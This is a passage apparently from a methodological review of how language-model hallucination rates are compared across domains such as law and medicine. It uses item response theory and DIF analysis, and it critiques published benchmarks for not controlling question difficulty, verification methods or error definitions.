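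The result can depend on how many questions a benchmark has in each domain. Suppose a benchmark has 40 law questions and 60 medical ones, and family B has a one-logit advantage on every law question and none in medicine. Matching models on total score spreads this advantage over the whole benchmark, so the law questions appear to favour B by about 0.6 logits and the medical questions appear to favour A by about 0.4. Only the law questions exceed the 0.43-logit threshold. The analyst drops them from the matching score, and the next round correctly shows a one-logit advantage in law and none in medicine.

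In the first round, with 60 law questions and 40 medical ones, law appears to favour B by about 0.4 logits and medicine appears to favour A by about 0.6. The analyst then drops the medical questions. In the next round, law appears fair and medicine appears to favour A by one logit, because the mix of questions has changed while the models have stayed the same.

Zwick found that purification improves detection when most of the DIF runs in one direction, but can reduce it when the DIF is balanced. Zwick recommends purification when the pattern is unknown. An advantage across a whole domain produces DIF in one direction, so purification should help as long as that domain supplies a minority of the questions.

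### What a flagged question means

A flagged question may be faulty, or it may reflect a real difference between groups in a skill that belongs in the test. Maeda and Lu studied this in 42,180 English and mathematics questions from American school tests. They trained a language model to predict each question's DIF from its text, for eight pairs of groups such as girls and boys, and estimated how much each word contributed to the prediction. The text explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on the pair.

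Many of the most influential words referred to content that the tests should cover. "Summarize" and "narrator" predicted DIF in favour of girls, while "decay" and "rounded" predicted DIF in favour of boys. Maeda and Lu suggest that girls may write better than boys with the same total score. Writing questions would then be flagged because they make up a smaller part of the test, even though they measure writing as intended. This may also explain why experts who review flagged questions often find nothing wrong with them.

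A word may predict DIF without causing it, and some influential words, such as "a" and "two", seem to be noise. The test developers had written the questions under strict rules against bias, so faulty questions should be rarer than in a benchmark without such rules. Names such as "John" and "Karen" tended to predict DIF in favour of white students, which is harder to explain by legitimate content.

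In a mostly medical benchmark, the few legal questions could show DIF in favour of a model family with more legal text in its training data. Deleting those questions would remove the difference that a domain comparison should measure. Questions can also be flagged because of how success is defined. Suppose family A knows more and family B abstains more, so that both avoid fabrication equally often overall. On a question that hardly any model can answer, B will abstain while A fabricates. The analyst will find DIF against A, caused by a difference in caution rather than a badly written question.

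Other flags are false alarms. If all 1,000 questions in a benchmark are fair, a test at the 5% level will still flag about 50. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* warns that when a test flags only about 5% of questions, a sizeable share of those flags may be false alarms.

### Models with domains built in

If differences between domains are part of what a benchmark should measure, an analyst can put the domain into the model from the start. The linear logistic test model does this by predicting a question's difficulty from its features:

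b = β₀ + β₁ × law + β₂ × obscurity + β₃ × (law × obscurity)

Here "law" is 1 for legal questions and 0 for medical ones. The last term, the domain-by-feature term, lets obscurity affect difficulty more in one domain than in the other. Suppose each step of obscurity adds 0.5 logits of difficulty in medicine and 0.8 in law, and questions about the most famous facts have a difficulty of 0 in both. A model with a trait level of 1 in both domains correctly answers 73% of the questions about the most famous facts in each domain. For questions two steps more obscure, it correctly answers 50% of the medical ones and 35% of the legal ones. The scores are enough to estimate this difference in slopes, but not the value of β₁.

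In its original form, the model assumes that the listed features explain all of a question's difficulty. Real questions also differ in ways that nobody has coded, so analysts add a random effect for each question. The sample size for comparing domains is then the number of questions. If the unexplained part of difficulty has a standard deviation of one logit and each domain has 50 questions, the difference in average difficulty between two domains has a standard error of 0.2 logits, which testing more models doesn't reduce.

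*Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 doctoral thesis, develops PrismEval, a related model for prompts. PrismEval separates the general effect of each prompt feature, such as the order of the answer options, from random effects on particular questions. Across five language models and 6,005 prompt configurations, scores depended strongly on the prompt, but only a small set of tasks showed difficulty shifts of their own. An analyst could separate a general effect of the legal domain from effects specific to a few legal questions in the same way.

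Multidimensional IRT instead gives each model a separate trait level in each domain. If one model family is relatively good at law, its trait level in law accounts for that, so a legal question no longer shows DIF for that reason alone. Any remaining DIF is specific to the question. The analyst can also estimate how strongly knowledge of law and knowledge of medicine correlate across models, but must still fix the average level in each domain by assumption.

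Detecting extra dimensions requires many models. With only 12 models, an observed correlation of 0.92 between two domains has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.73 to 0.98, even if each model's level is known exactly.

### Few models, many of them related

Psychometric tests were built for large groups of people. Maeda and Lu write that DIF analysis needs at least hundreds of test-takers per group, and their own study compares an average of about 1,300 girls and 1,300 boys per question. AI studies usually have fewer test-takers and many more questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses 192 models and more than 5,000 questions. *Lost in Benchmarks?*, by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, fits a neural version of IRT to 12 models on 11 benchmarks.

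Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well IRT works under such conditions. They took item parameters and distributions of model ability from six widely used benchmarks and simulated response matrices under three IRT models. Because they had set the true values themselves, they could check the estimates against them. Across 18,000 conditions, they compared four estimation methods:

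- Marginal maximum likelihood averages over the possible trait levels of each test-taker to find the item parameters.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many samples from the range of plausible parameter values.
- Variational inference approximates that range with simpler distributions, which is faster.
- A neural network estimates the traits and item parameters from the responses.

The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled up could give unreliable model rankings and item parameters when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. This matters for DIF because comparing item parameters requires good estimates of them.

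Skewed ability distributions also cause problems in tests for people. *Parameter Recovery with Marginal Maximum Likelihood and Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation* (2018), which simulated questions with partial credit, found larger errors in all parameter estimates when the trait distribution was skewed than when it was normal or uniform. Monte Carlo gave less biased estimates of discrimination under normal and uniform distributions, while marginal maximum likelihood gave less biased ones under skewed distributions. Abilities in a pool of many weak open models and a few strong commercial ones could easily be skewed.

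The standard tests also count each model as an independent test-taker, which is a problem when models are related, like the many variants of the same base models in the MMLU data of Xie and colleagues. If the 160 models in the Mantel-Haenszel example were groups of four near-identical variants, they would provide about as much information as 40 independent models. The odds ratio would still be 3, but its 95% confidence interval would widen from 1.4–6.4 to about 0.7–13.6, so the DIF would no longer be statistically significant.

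Chen Kaptur (2024) makes the same criticism of health surveys, where respondents belong to larger units such as regions. The usual forms of Mantel-Haenszel, logistic regression and the IRT likelihood-ratio test ignore this structure, but multilevel models can include it. Analysts could also treat base models as the units. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) leaves out a model's whole family when predicting its score, so that closely related models cannot make the prediction look better than it is. For DIF, an analyst could leave out one base model and all its variants at a time and check whether the item is still flagged.

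### When models answer different questions

Given these difficulties, one alternative is to use simple averages. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) compared them with a two-parameter IRT model in four simulated settings. In three of these, some systems faced mainly easy or mainly hard conditions. The table shows the correlation between each method's ranking and the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

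| Setting | Share of results available | Range of difficulty (logits) | Simple average | IRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmark | 100% | 1.6 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 2.5 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 2.5 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products | 67% | 3.5 | 0.809 | 1.000 |

Kang then varied the share of missing results from 0 to 70% and the range of difficulty from 0.5 to 5, in 150 combinations with 15 datasets each. When the missing results depended on difficulty, the correlation for averages fell to 0.24 at the most extreme combination, while the correlation for IRT stayed at 0.993 or higher in every combination. When results were missing at random, the correlation for averages never fell below 0.77. Averages can fail because systems with different trait levels can have the same success rate if they answer questions of different difficulty. A system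 with a trait level of 2 succeeds 73% of the time on questions of difficulty 1, and so does a system at −0.5 on questions of difficulty −1.5.

IRT did so well with only 8 to 12 systems partly because Kang generated the data from the same two-parameter model that the analysis used. Each system also had 100 to 1,000 attempts at each condition, whereas benchmarks often record one answer per question, so Jiang and colleagues' warnings about small sets of models still apply. Kang also gave each system a single ability across all conditions, so the simulation can't show whether IRT would recover a difference in a system's ability between law and medicine.

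When every model answers every question, averages rank models well. But a hallucination rate per attempted answer leaves out the questions on which a model abstains, and models can abstain on the hard ones. Suppose law and medicine each have 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and a model would get 10% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones wrong in both domains. In medicine it answers everything and makes 40 errors, a rate of 40%. In law it abstains on 40 of the hard questions and makes 12 errors in 60 attempts, a rate of 20%. The rate is lower in law because the model abstains more there, even though it is no more accurate on questions of the same difficulty.

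Treating abstentions as missing data in an IRT model would correct for the difficulty of the questions a language model answers, but not for its ability to identify which particular questions it can answer. If the language model abstains mainly where it would have been wrong, the IRT model will still overestimate its knowledge.

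## Domain gaps as published

The main published comparisons of domains use plain rates or net scores without the difficulty corrections described above, so the gaps they report could come from anything else that differed between domains, such as how hard the questions were.

### The best model in each domain

AA-Omniscience, which Jackson and colleagues released in November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or removed ambiguous ones. The models answer without web search or other tools, and are told in the prompt that it is better to admit ignorance than to give a wrong answer.

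The main score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. With the same letters as in the hallucination rates above, it is

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + n)

A model with as many wrong answers as correct ones scores 0. Claude 4.1 Opus, the best of the 36 models at launch, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above 0. Claude 4.1 Opus also led in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and science. Some weaker models' ranks also varied by domain. For example, Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science.

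Every model answered the same law questions, so we can conclude that Claude 4.1 Opus did better on them than GPT-5.1. But the scores don't establish that models in general are worse at law than at medicine, especially given how Jackson and colleagues chose the questions.

They tested each question on models from several companies to make sure the final set was hard enough. This screening can hide a real gap between domains. Suppose models can answer 80% of the candidate medical questions and 50% of the candidate law questions. If the screening removes easy questions from each domain until accuracy falls to 40%, the benchmark will show no gap, even though the models knew more about medicine. Screening can also create a gap if it removes more easy questions from one domain than from the other.

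The rules for writing questions also differ between domains. In most domains, a question must not depend on details of a particular source, such as page numbers. Law is an exception, because lawyers need to know specific sections and provisions. Remembering which section of a statute contains a rule may be harder than remembering the rule itself.

Jackson and colleagues present the domain scores in a chart that colours each domain separately, from red for its lowest score to green for its highest. A top score of −5 in law and a top score of 20 in health would both be fully green. The chart therefore doesn't show the average difference between domains.

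Even the ranking of models within law depends on how hard the law questions are, because the index penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. Suppose model A answers 90% of the questions correctly and the rest wrongly, while model B answers 75% correctly and abstains on the rest. A scores 80 and B scores 75. If every question were 2.2 logits harder, A would answer 50% correctly and score 0, while B would answer 25% correctly and score 25. A cautious model can therefore lead in one domain and trail in another only because the questions in the first are harder.

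Jackson and colleagues released 600 of the questions to the public, an average of about 100 per domain, and warn that this set is too small for reliable domain results. For a model with 36% correct and 31% wrong answers, which is roughly the overall record of Claude 4.1 Opus, the index from 100 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 16 points. With the full set's 1,000 questions per domain, the margin is about 5 points.

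Scores have risen a great deal since the launch. Before the October 2026 update to version 1.1, the results page of Jackson and colleagues listed GPT-6 Astra first with an index of 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. The page still coloured each domain on its own scale. In version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the public questions and the easy ones, added new questions and revised faulty ones. If the update removed more easy questions in health than in law, the gap between the two domains will have changed even for models that stayed the same.

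On version 1.1, Artificial Analysis reports the lowest hallucination rates for Gemini 4 Argon (4%), Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) and Command A+ (14%). These are overall rates, calculated over the questions a model did not answer correctly, so they measure restraint more than knowledge. Before the update, the lowest rate was 1%, for the small model MiniCPM5-1B.

### Invented references in four research fields

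*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) asked ten language models for important papers on 101 topics in four research fields. A program then searched the scholarly databases CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar for each of the 69,557 resulting references. A reference counted as hallucinated if no database had a close enough match.

| Field | Hallucination rate per reference |
|---|---|
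| Natural language processing (NLP) and AI | 26.6% |
| Biomedicine | 39.4% |
| Climate and environmental science | 41.8% |
| Structural engineering | 50.1% |

Naser measures the strength of this relationship with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. With only two outcomes, hallucinated or not, it is the square root of the chi-square statistic divided by the number of references:

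V = √(2,603.5 / 69,557) = 0.193

For the choice of model, V is 0.236, so the field mattered almost as much as the model did.

The chi-square test treats the references as independent, but they come from only 25 or 26 topics per field. If the rates for topics within a field have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two fields has a standard error of about 4 points. Chance could then explain the 2.4-point gap between climate science and biomedicine, but the 23.5-point gap between structural engineering and NLP would still be far too large to be chance.

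Naser attributes the order of the fields to training data. Research on NLP and AI is common in the preprints, blogs and conference proceedings that models learn from, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals with fewer readers. Other results fit this explanation. Every model had a higher rate when the prompt asked for recent papers than when it asked for foundational ones, 74.1% against 55.0% on average. The verified references were also cited unusually often, with a median of about 360 to 1,130 citations depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in these fields.

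If training coverage is the cause, the gap comes from how many real papers models can recall in each field and need not involve any difference in how readily they invent them. The prompt instructed models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. A model that can recall ten papers on an NLP topic can fill the list with real ones. If it can recall only four on a structural engineering topic, it has to invent four more or list fewer than eight. A model that always fills the list would invent 0% of its citations in the first field and 50% in the second while following the same policy in both.

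The choice of topics could have the same effect. The NLP topics include transformer architectures and chain-of-thought reasoning, which have many well-known papers. The structural engineering topics include post-tensioned timber connections and the robustness of truss structures. Comparing equally broad topics might show a smaller gap.

Another explanation is that the databases cover some fields better than others. Naser included Semantic Scholar partly because it adds papers in computer science and biomedicine that CrossRef may lack, and these fields have the lowest rates. A real paper in structural engineering has fewer chances to be matched. Naser acknowledges that indexing differs between disciplines, but treats this mainly as a reason for caution about fields outside the study, such as law.

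The matching rule is a more serious problem. It gives each reference up to 100 points:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

A reference counts as real in the table's rates only if it scores at least 80. Suppose a model names the right authors and year but leaves out a subtitle that makes up half the words of the title. The reference scores 30 + 20 + 20 = 70 and counts as hallucinated. If long subtitles are more common in one field than in another, the rule alone will produce a gap between their rates.

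Naser's own checks suggest that such errors are frequent. A language model with web search looked up a sample of references and found that 71 of 75 with scores from 65 to 79 were real, as were 8 of 75 with lower scores. About 58% of all the references that count as hallucinated in the main results scored from 65 to 79. Together, these figures imply that about 60% of the supposed hallucinations were real papers:

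0.58 × 71/75 + 0.42 × 8/75 ≈ 0.59

The overall hallucination rate would then be about 17% instead of 42%. Errors on this scale could explain the entire gap between fields. If the true rate were 17% in every field, 36% of the supposed hallucinations in NLP and 66% of those in structural engineering would have to be real papers. Both figures are plausible when the average is about 60%.

Naser doesn't break down the checks by field, so we don't know whether the errors were distributed this way. The results for individual models show that the threshold can change a comparison. When references with scores of 65 or more count as real, the rate for Kimi K2.5 falls from 47% to 24%, but its rank drops from sixth to last because most other models improve more. Naser has published the data, so other researchers could recalculate the rates for the four fields using this threshold.

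The rates also mix different tasks. The overall rate of 42% is lower than both the rate for recent papers and the rate for foundational papers, which is possible only if it includes references from other prompts. In some of Naser's prompts, models chose papers from a supplied list, so they would probably have invented few. If these prompts accounted for a larger share of the references in one field than in another, they would also affect the gap between those fields.

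### A different dataset for each domain

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) reports the largest gap. It tested four small open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and found a hallucination rate of 93% in the "scientific" domain, 74% in "open-domain" question answering and 2.5% in the "commonsense" domain. Each figure is based on 200 responses to 50 questions.

Each domain is a separate, existing dataset. The scientific questions come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The open-domain questions come from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. The commonsense questions come from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science exams. The 37-fold difference between "science" and "commonsense" is thus largely a difference between two sets of science questions, only one of which was designed to mislead.

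The formats differ too. A random pick from four options is right a quarter of the time, whereas a random answer to an open question is almost never right. A program labelled the responses by comparing them with each dataset's answers: lists of correct and incorrect answers for TruthfulQA, short passages for Natural Questions and an answer key for ARC-Challenge. Cherif notes that this can miss some errors. The program found no errors from three of the four models on ARC-Challenge, which is surprising for such small models, so the 2.5% may be too low.

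Cherif concedes that the choice of datasets and their difficulty strongly influence the results, but still advises practitioners to set a separate hallucination-detection threshold for each domain. A threshold tuned on TruthfulQA would suit a scientific application only if its users asked similarly misleading questions. If they asked ordinary exam questions, the detector would raise far too many alarms. When Cherif applied thresholds from TruthfulQA to ARC-Challenge, the detector's F1 score was 0.06 out of 1. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of hallucinations caught.

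### Conversations about law, medicine, research and code

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compares law and medicine directly. Each simulated conversation begins with one of 950 prepared questions, and a second language model then asks two follow-up questions. The model under test has to cite sources for its factual claims. The table gives hallucination rates in percent for some of the models tested.

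| Model | Law | Medicine | Research | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 74.6 |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 70.0 | 95.0 | 93.5 | 61.8 |

Without web search, every model had a higher hallucination rate in medicine than in law, by between 18 and 41 percentage points. A claim counts as hallucinated if the cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support it, so Claude Opus 4.5's 86% rate in medicine can include true statements with poor citations. Unsupported content was much more common than nonexistent sources. On research questions, 84% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims failed the content check and 39% failed the reference check.

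The questions also came from different sources. Most of the legal questions came from an earlier evaluation of legal research tools. One example is whether a witness's testimony is admissible, which a model can answer from general rules of evidence. GPT-5-mini wrote the medical questions from published clinical guidelines. One example is about the role of a class of cancer drugs "according to authoritative guidelines", and a model has to recall what particular documents contain to support its answer.

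The results with web search suggest that access to these documents explains much of the medical gap. Search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's rate by 56 points in medicine and 12 in law, which left the two fields about level. For GPT-5.2-thinking, search reduced the gap from 40 points to 13. Search would be less likely to shrink the gap this much if it came mainly from models tending to make more unsupported claims about medicine.

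Fan and colleagues calculate the coding rates as the share of responses that contain at least one invented package, function or argument, whereas the rates in other domains are the share of claims that are hallucinated. If each coding response contained five items that could be wrong, and errors were independent, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 25.7% per response would correspond to about 6% per item. Under the same assumptions, if 10% of claims were false in every domain, a domain scored by response would show a rate of 41%.

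In the domains with citations, hallucination rates rose from turn to turn, partly because models repeated their earlier false references. In coding, the rates fell because follow-up questions tended to be about narrower problems. Longer conversations might therefore widen the gap between coding and the other domains.

A language model with web search judged the claims. On ten research responses, its verdicts on content matched those of two human annotators 88% of the time. Its accuracy could differ between law and medicine, but it would have to be much worse in one than in the other to explain a 40-point gap.

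As with AA-Omniscience, the order of the models within each domain is easier to interpret. DeepSeek-Reasoner had a lower rate than Kimi-K2-thinking in law (56% against 70%) but a higher one in coding (75% against 62%). Differences in question difficulty or unit between the domains would not readily explain this reversal, which suggests that the two models have different relative strengths, at least on these questions.

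Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller test of whether the domain itself matters. They asked 350 short questions about obscure or invented items in the arts, geography, history, research and science, and found no clear dependence on domain. In the arts and research, where they used the same question templates for both kinds of item, models tended to give false answers about obscure works but abstain on invented ones. Each group had only 50 questions, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and the test did not include law, medicine or coding. It can't rule out moderate gaps between those fields.

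### What changed along with the domain

None of the four studies changed only the domain. The first two defined an error the same way throughout, but their questions also differed in other ways that could affect the rates.

| Study | Items | Difficulty | Verifier | Definition of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues | New questions for each domain; only law may ask about specific provisions | Screened against leading models, not matched between domains | Same grading model | Same: a wrong answer |
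| Naser | 25 or 26 topics per field | Fields differ in how many well-known papers they have | Same databases, which may cover some fields better | Same: no match scoring at least 80 |
| Cherif | A different dataset and format for each domain | From school exams to questions built on misconceptions | Automatic comparison with each dataset's own answers | Depends on the dataset's answer format |
| Fan and colleagues | Legal and coding questions mostly from or modelled on earlier studies; research and medical questions written by GPT-5-mini | Not matched between domains | Citation checks, except in coding | An unsupported claim, or in coding a response with any invented element |

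## Studies that hold the difficulty of the questions fixed

Differences in question difficulty might explain the published gaps between domains. Comparing domains on equally difficult questions would test this. No published study appears to have matched questions from fields such as law and medicine on a common scale of difficulty and then compared how often models make things up. Several studies partly address difficulty, mostly by relating errors to how well known a subject is.

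### Yardsticks for difficulty

| Yardstick | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the subject, such as Wikipedia page views | Cheap, and independent of the models' answers | Describes the subject rather than the fact in question |
| Frequency in training text | Closest to what a model has learned from | Many developers keep their training text private |
| Success rate of people | Independent of the models' answers | People and models find different things hard |
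| Success rate of other models | Available for any question | Already contains any weakness that models share |

Researchers often use page views to estimate how frequently a subject appears in training text. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) uses them because counting every mention of a subject in billions of words takes enormous computing power or gives noisy results. Human success rates can be a misleading measure of how hard a question is for a model, even when the question is simple. OpenAI researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time, although there is only one.

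Other models' success rates are a circular measure of question difficulty when the goal is to compare accuracy across fields. If a tester picks questions that other models answer correctly equally often in each field, average accuracy will barely differ between fields, even if models really know less about law. The screening of questions for AA-Omniscience has the same problem.

Matching the fields on correct answers makes it circular to compare how much models know in each, but a tester could still compare how readily they answer when they don't know. For example, models that answer 60% of the selected questions correctly in each field might give false answers to three quarters of the remaining questions in law and a quarter of those in medicine.

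### Popularity and accuracy

Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions of 16 types, such as who directed a film. GPT-3 answered 35% of them correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. A model with 6 billion parameters answered 15% of those 4,000 correctly, so the advantage of larger models came mostly from popular subjects.

The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for GPT-3, the highest of the ten models, so popularity accounted for only about 16% of the variation in whether its answers were correct. Accuracy rose with popularity when the question asked for a director, but not when it asked for a country, which models can often guess from a name. Two domains could therefore have equally popular subjects and still differ in difficulty because their questions ask for different kinds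 of facts.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) made the comparison by domain in *Head-to-Tail*, using 18,171 questions covering films, books, academic research and a general category. They sorted the subjects in each domain into three tiers, each with a third of that domain's total popularity, and told the models to reply "unsure" when they lacked confidence. The table shows results for the most popular tier, in percent. The fabrication rates, calculated from the published figures, are shares of the questions that were not answered correctly.

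| Domain | GPT-4: accuracy | GPT-4: fabrication | Llama 2 70B: accuracy | Llama 2 70B: fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 59 | 36 | 39 | 46 |
| Books | 23 | 32 | 15 | 61 |
| Academic research | 16 | 12 | 13 | 40 |
| General | 48 | 58 | 10 | 25 |

Accuracy still differs widely between domains within the tier. GPT-4's accuracy was more than 40 points higher on films than on research, compared with 32 points across all tiers. But how the domains rank by fabrication depends on the model. When the models didn't give a correct answer, GPT-4 was most likely to fabricate on general questions, while Llama 2 was least likely to fabricate on them. A fixed difference in difficulty between the domains would not easily explain this reversal.

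However, the tiers don't match popularity across domains. The top tier holds 767 film titles but 1.8 million academic articles, so the typical article in it must be far more obscure than the typical film. The 40-point gap between films and research could be smaller if the tiers used the same absolute cut-offs for both.

Of the questions GPT-4 didn't answer correctly, it fabricated answers to 39% in the most popular tier and 20% in the least popular. For Llama 2, the share rose from 36% to 41%. GPT-4 seems to have been better at recognizing when it lacked information about an obscure subject.

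### Results on newer models

Obscure subjects remain difficult for newer language models. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, asked three language models to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. A program split each response into individual claims and checked them against evidence. The evidence supported 74% to 88% of GPT-5's claims about the most popular subjects and 50% to 63% of its claims about the least popular. Scores still differed between domains.

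This is the closest existing design to a matched comparison, but its tiers have the same flaw as those in *Head-to-Tail*. The most popular disasters averaged about 1.1 million page views each in 2024, against 440,000 for the most popular cars and 250,000 for the most popular rivers. The measure of popularity also matters. English and Chinese Wikipedia page views correlated at about 0.6 for rivers and cars but only 0.16 for disasters, so a tester who matched on Chinese page views would pick very different disasters than one who matched on English page views.

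In another recent study, popularity did not consistently predict measured accuracy. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models to state what they knew about Wikipedia subjects. For more popular subjects, the share of statements that the evidence supported was higher for DeepSeek V3.2, lower for GPT-5.4 and about the same for Llama 4 Scout. The decline for GPT-5.4 may come partly from the limited evidence used to check the statements. The evidence for each subject was its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents, and in a sample, 20 documents contained only 41% of the information in 200. A model that knows a lot about a famous subject can make more true statements that the documents don't cover.

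*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested how well models link phrases in medical text to the numeric codes of SNOMED CT, a catalogue of clinical concepts. A concept's frequency in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries barely predicted the rate of invented codes, with a correlation of −0.04, which accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation. But hospitals rarely publish discharge summaries, so a concept's frequency in them may be a poor guide to how often its code appears in training text.

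A question's difficulty also depends on its plausible wrong answers. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models had to choose between two scientists. A GPT model at its high setting chose wrongly 8% of the time when the wrong scientist was more famous, and 14% otherwise. Models may know enough about famous people to rule them out.

Popularity can make one kind of error more common. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates false answers that draw on a model's learned associations with the subject from those that don't. For Llama 3 8B, false answers overall fell from 95% on the least popular subjects to 48% on the most popular, but those that drew on associations rose from 1% to 14%. A field with many famous subjects could therefore have fewer errors overall but more of the confident misconceptions that abstention does little to prevent.

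### Facts that appear only once in the training text

The 2025 paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives a mathematical reason to expect more errors where many facts are rare:

1. Some facts are arbitrary, meaning that no pattern allows a reader to work them out. A stranger's birthday is an example.
2. The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose it is 20% for birthdays.
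3. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, this share estimates the chance that the next example will concern a fact that has not appeared yet. If a sample contains many one-off facts, further sampling will probably turn up many new ones.
4. When a birthday is missing from the training text, the model has no reason to prefer the right date to the 364 wrong ones, so almost any date it gives will be wrong.
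5. A base model, which has only learned to imitate text, gives a date about as often as the text does. It will therefore be wrong about at least roughly 20% of birthdays.

The theorem states that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ is the model's miscalibration, the mismatch between its probabilities and the frequencies in the text. If s is 20%, m is 364, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the floor is 18%.

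If 30% of the arbitrary facts in legal text and 10% of those in medical text appeared only once, the theorem's minimum error rate would be about 20 percentage points higher in law. This prediction applies to base models. Rare facts still leave gaps in a finished chatbot's knowledge, but a chatbot trained to admit those gaps can abstain instead of fabricating an answer, as GPT-4 often did on obscure subjects in *Head-to-Tail*.

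The prediction also covers only arbitrary facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion. It does not cover how a court would apply a general rule, which a model may be able to infer. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) finds no statistical reason for base models to make errors about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data, such as references to books and articles. The same should be true of court decisions that later decisions cite many times, so rarity alone would not explain why models invent citations to well-known cases.

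### How the mix of court cases changes the rate for law

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, show that difficulty can vary within a single domain. They sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the American federal courts and asked GPT-4 and three other models about them. Averaged over the tasks with known answers, hallucination rates were lowest for the Supreme Court, higher for the courts of appeals and highest for the district courts.

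A benchmark's choice of cases can therefore change the hallucination rate it measures for law. When asked for a case's central holding, the legal principle it stands for, GPT-4 hallucinated at least 60% of the time for Supreme Court cases and 83% for courts of appeals. At these rates, a benchmark of 80% Supreme Court cases and 20% appeals cases would give a rate of 65%. Reversing the proportions would raise it to 78% for the same model and field.

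Prominence probably explains part of the pattern. Among Supreme Court cases, three of the four models made far fewer errors on the most-cited tenth. Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024), a summary by the same researchers, suggests that training data cover such cases better. But the models did worst on cases from the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally regard as the most influential appeals court.

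The questions also become harder at lower court levels. When asked which court decided a case, GPT-4 was wrong 0% of the time for the Supreme Court, 49% for the courts of appeals and 83% for the district courts. The citation in the prompt reveals the level of the court, which leaves one possible answer for the Supreme Court, 13 for the courts of appeals and 94 for the district courts. Even if all the cases were equally prominent, guessing would succeed less often at the lower levels.

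On another task the order reversed. With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 gave a false citation for 69% of Supreme Court cases but only 27% of district court cases. Abstention may be one reason, because Dahl and colleagues count it as a non-hallucination. They describe abstentions as generally rare, but when GPT-4 was asked to quote from district court opinions, its hallucination rate was 0.1% without worked examples and 74% with them. It probably declined to answer without the examples, since it is unlikely to have quoted nearly all of these opinions correctly.

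### Difficulty and the skills that questions require

One way to handle such differences is to describe a benchmark by its whole distribution of difficulty. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, an October paper, write a model's score as

score = sum over difficulties of (share of questions × success rate)

The paper measures the distance between two distributions of question difficulty as the average amount questions would have to move along the difficulty scale to turn one into the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, 10 of the 25 benchmarks were at least 0.10 from an even distribution, and the medical benchmark MedQA was 0.157 away.

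A theorem in the paper limits how much this can distort a comparison of two models. If the gap between the models changes by at most 5 points for each tenth of the scale, their gap on MedQA can differ from their gap on an evenly spread benchmark by at most 0.5 × 0.157, or about 8 points.

The same idea could be applied to the law and medical questions by reweighting them to a common distribution of difficulty. The paper's difficulty estimates can't be used for this, because they come from other models' answers and the researchers rescaled them separately for each benchmark. A score of 0.5 on MedQA may not represent the same difficulty as 0.5 on a physics benchmark. The paper also studies success rather than fabrication, and its seven domains don't include law.

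Questions of equal difficulty can still require different skills. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds separate sets of questions for four causes of error and tests 24 models on them. The table shows error rates in percent for three of the models.

| Cause | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | 5.6 | 6.4 | 12.8 |
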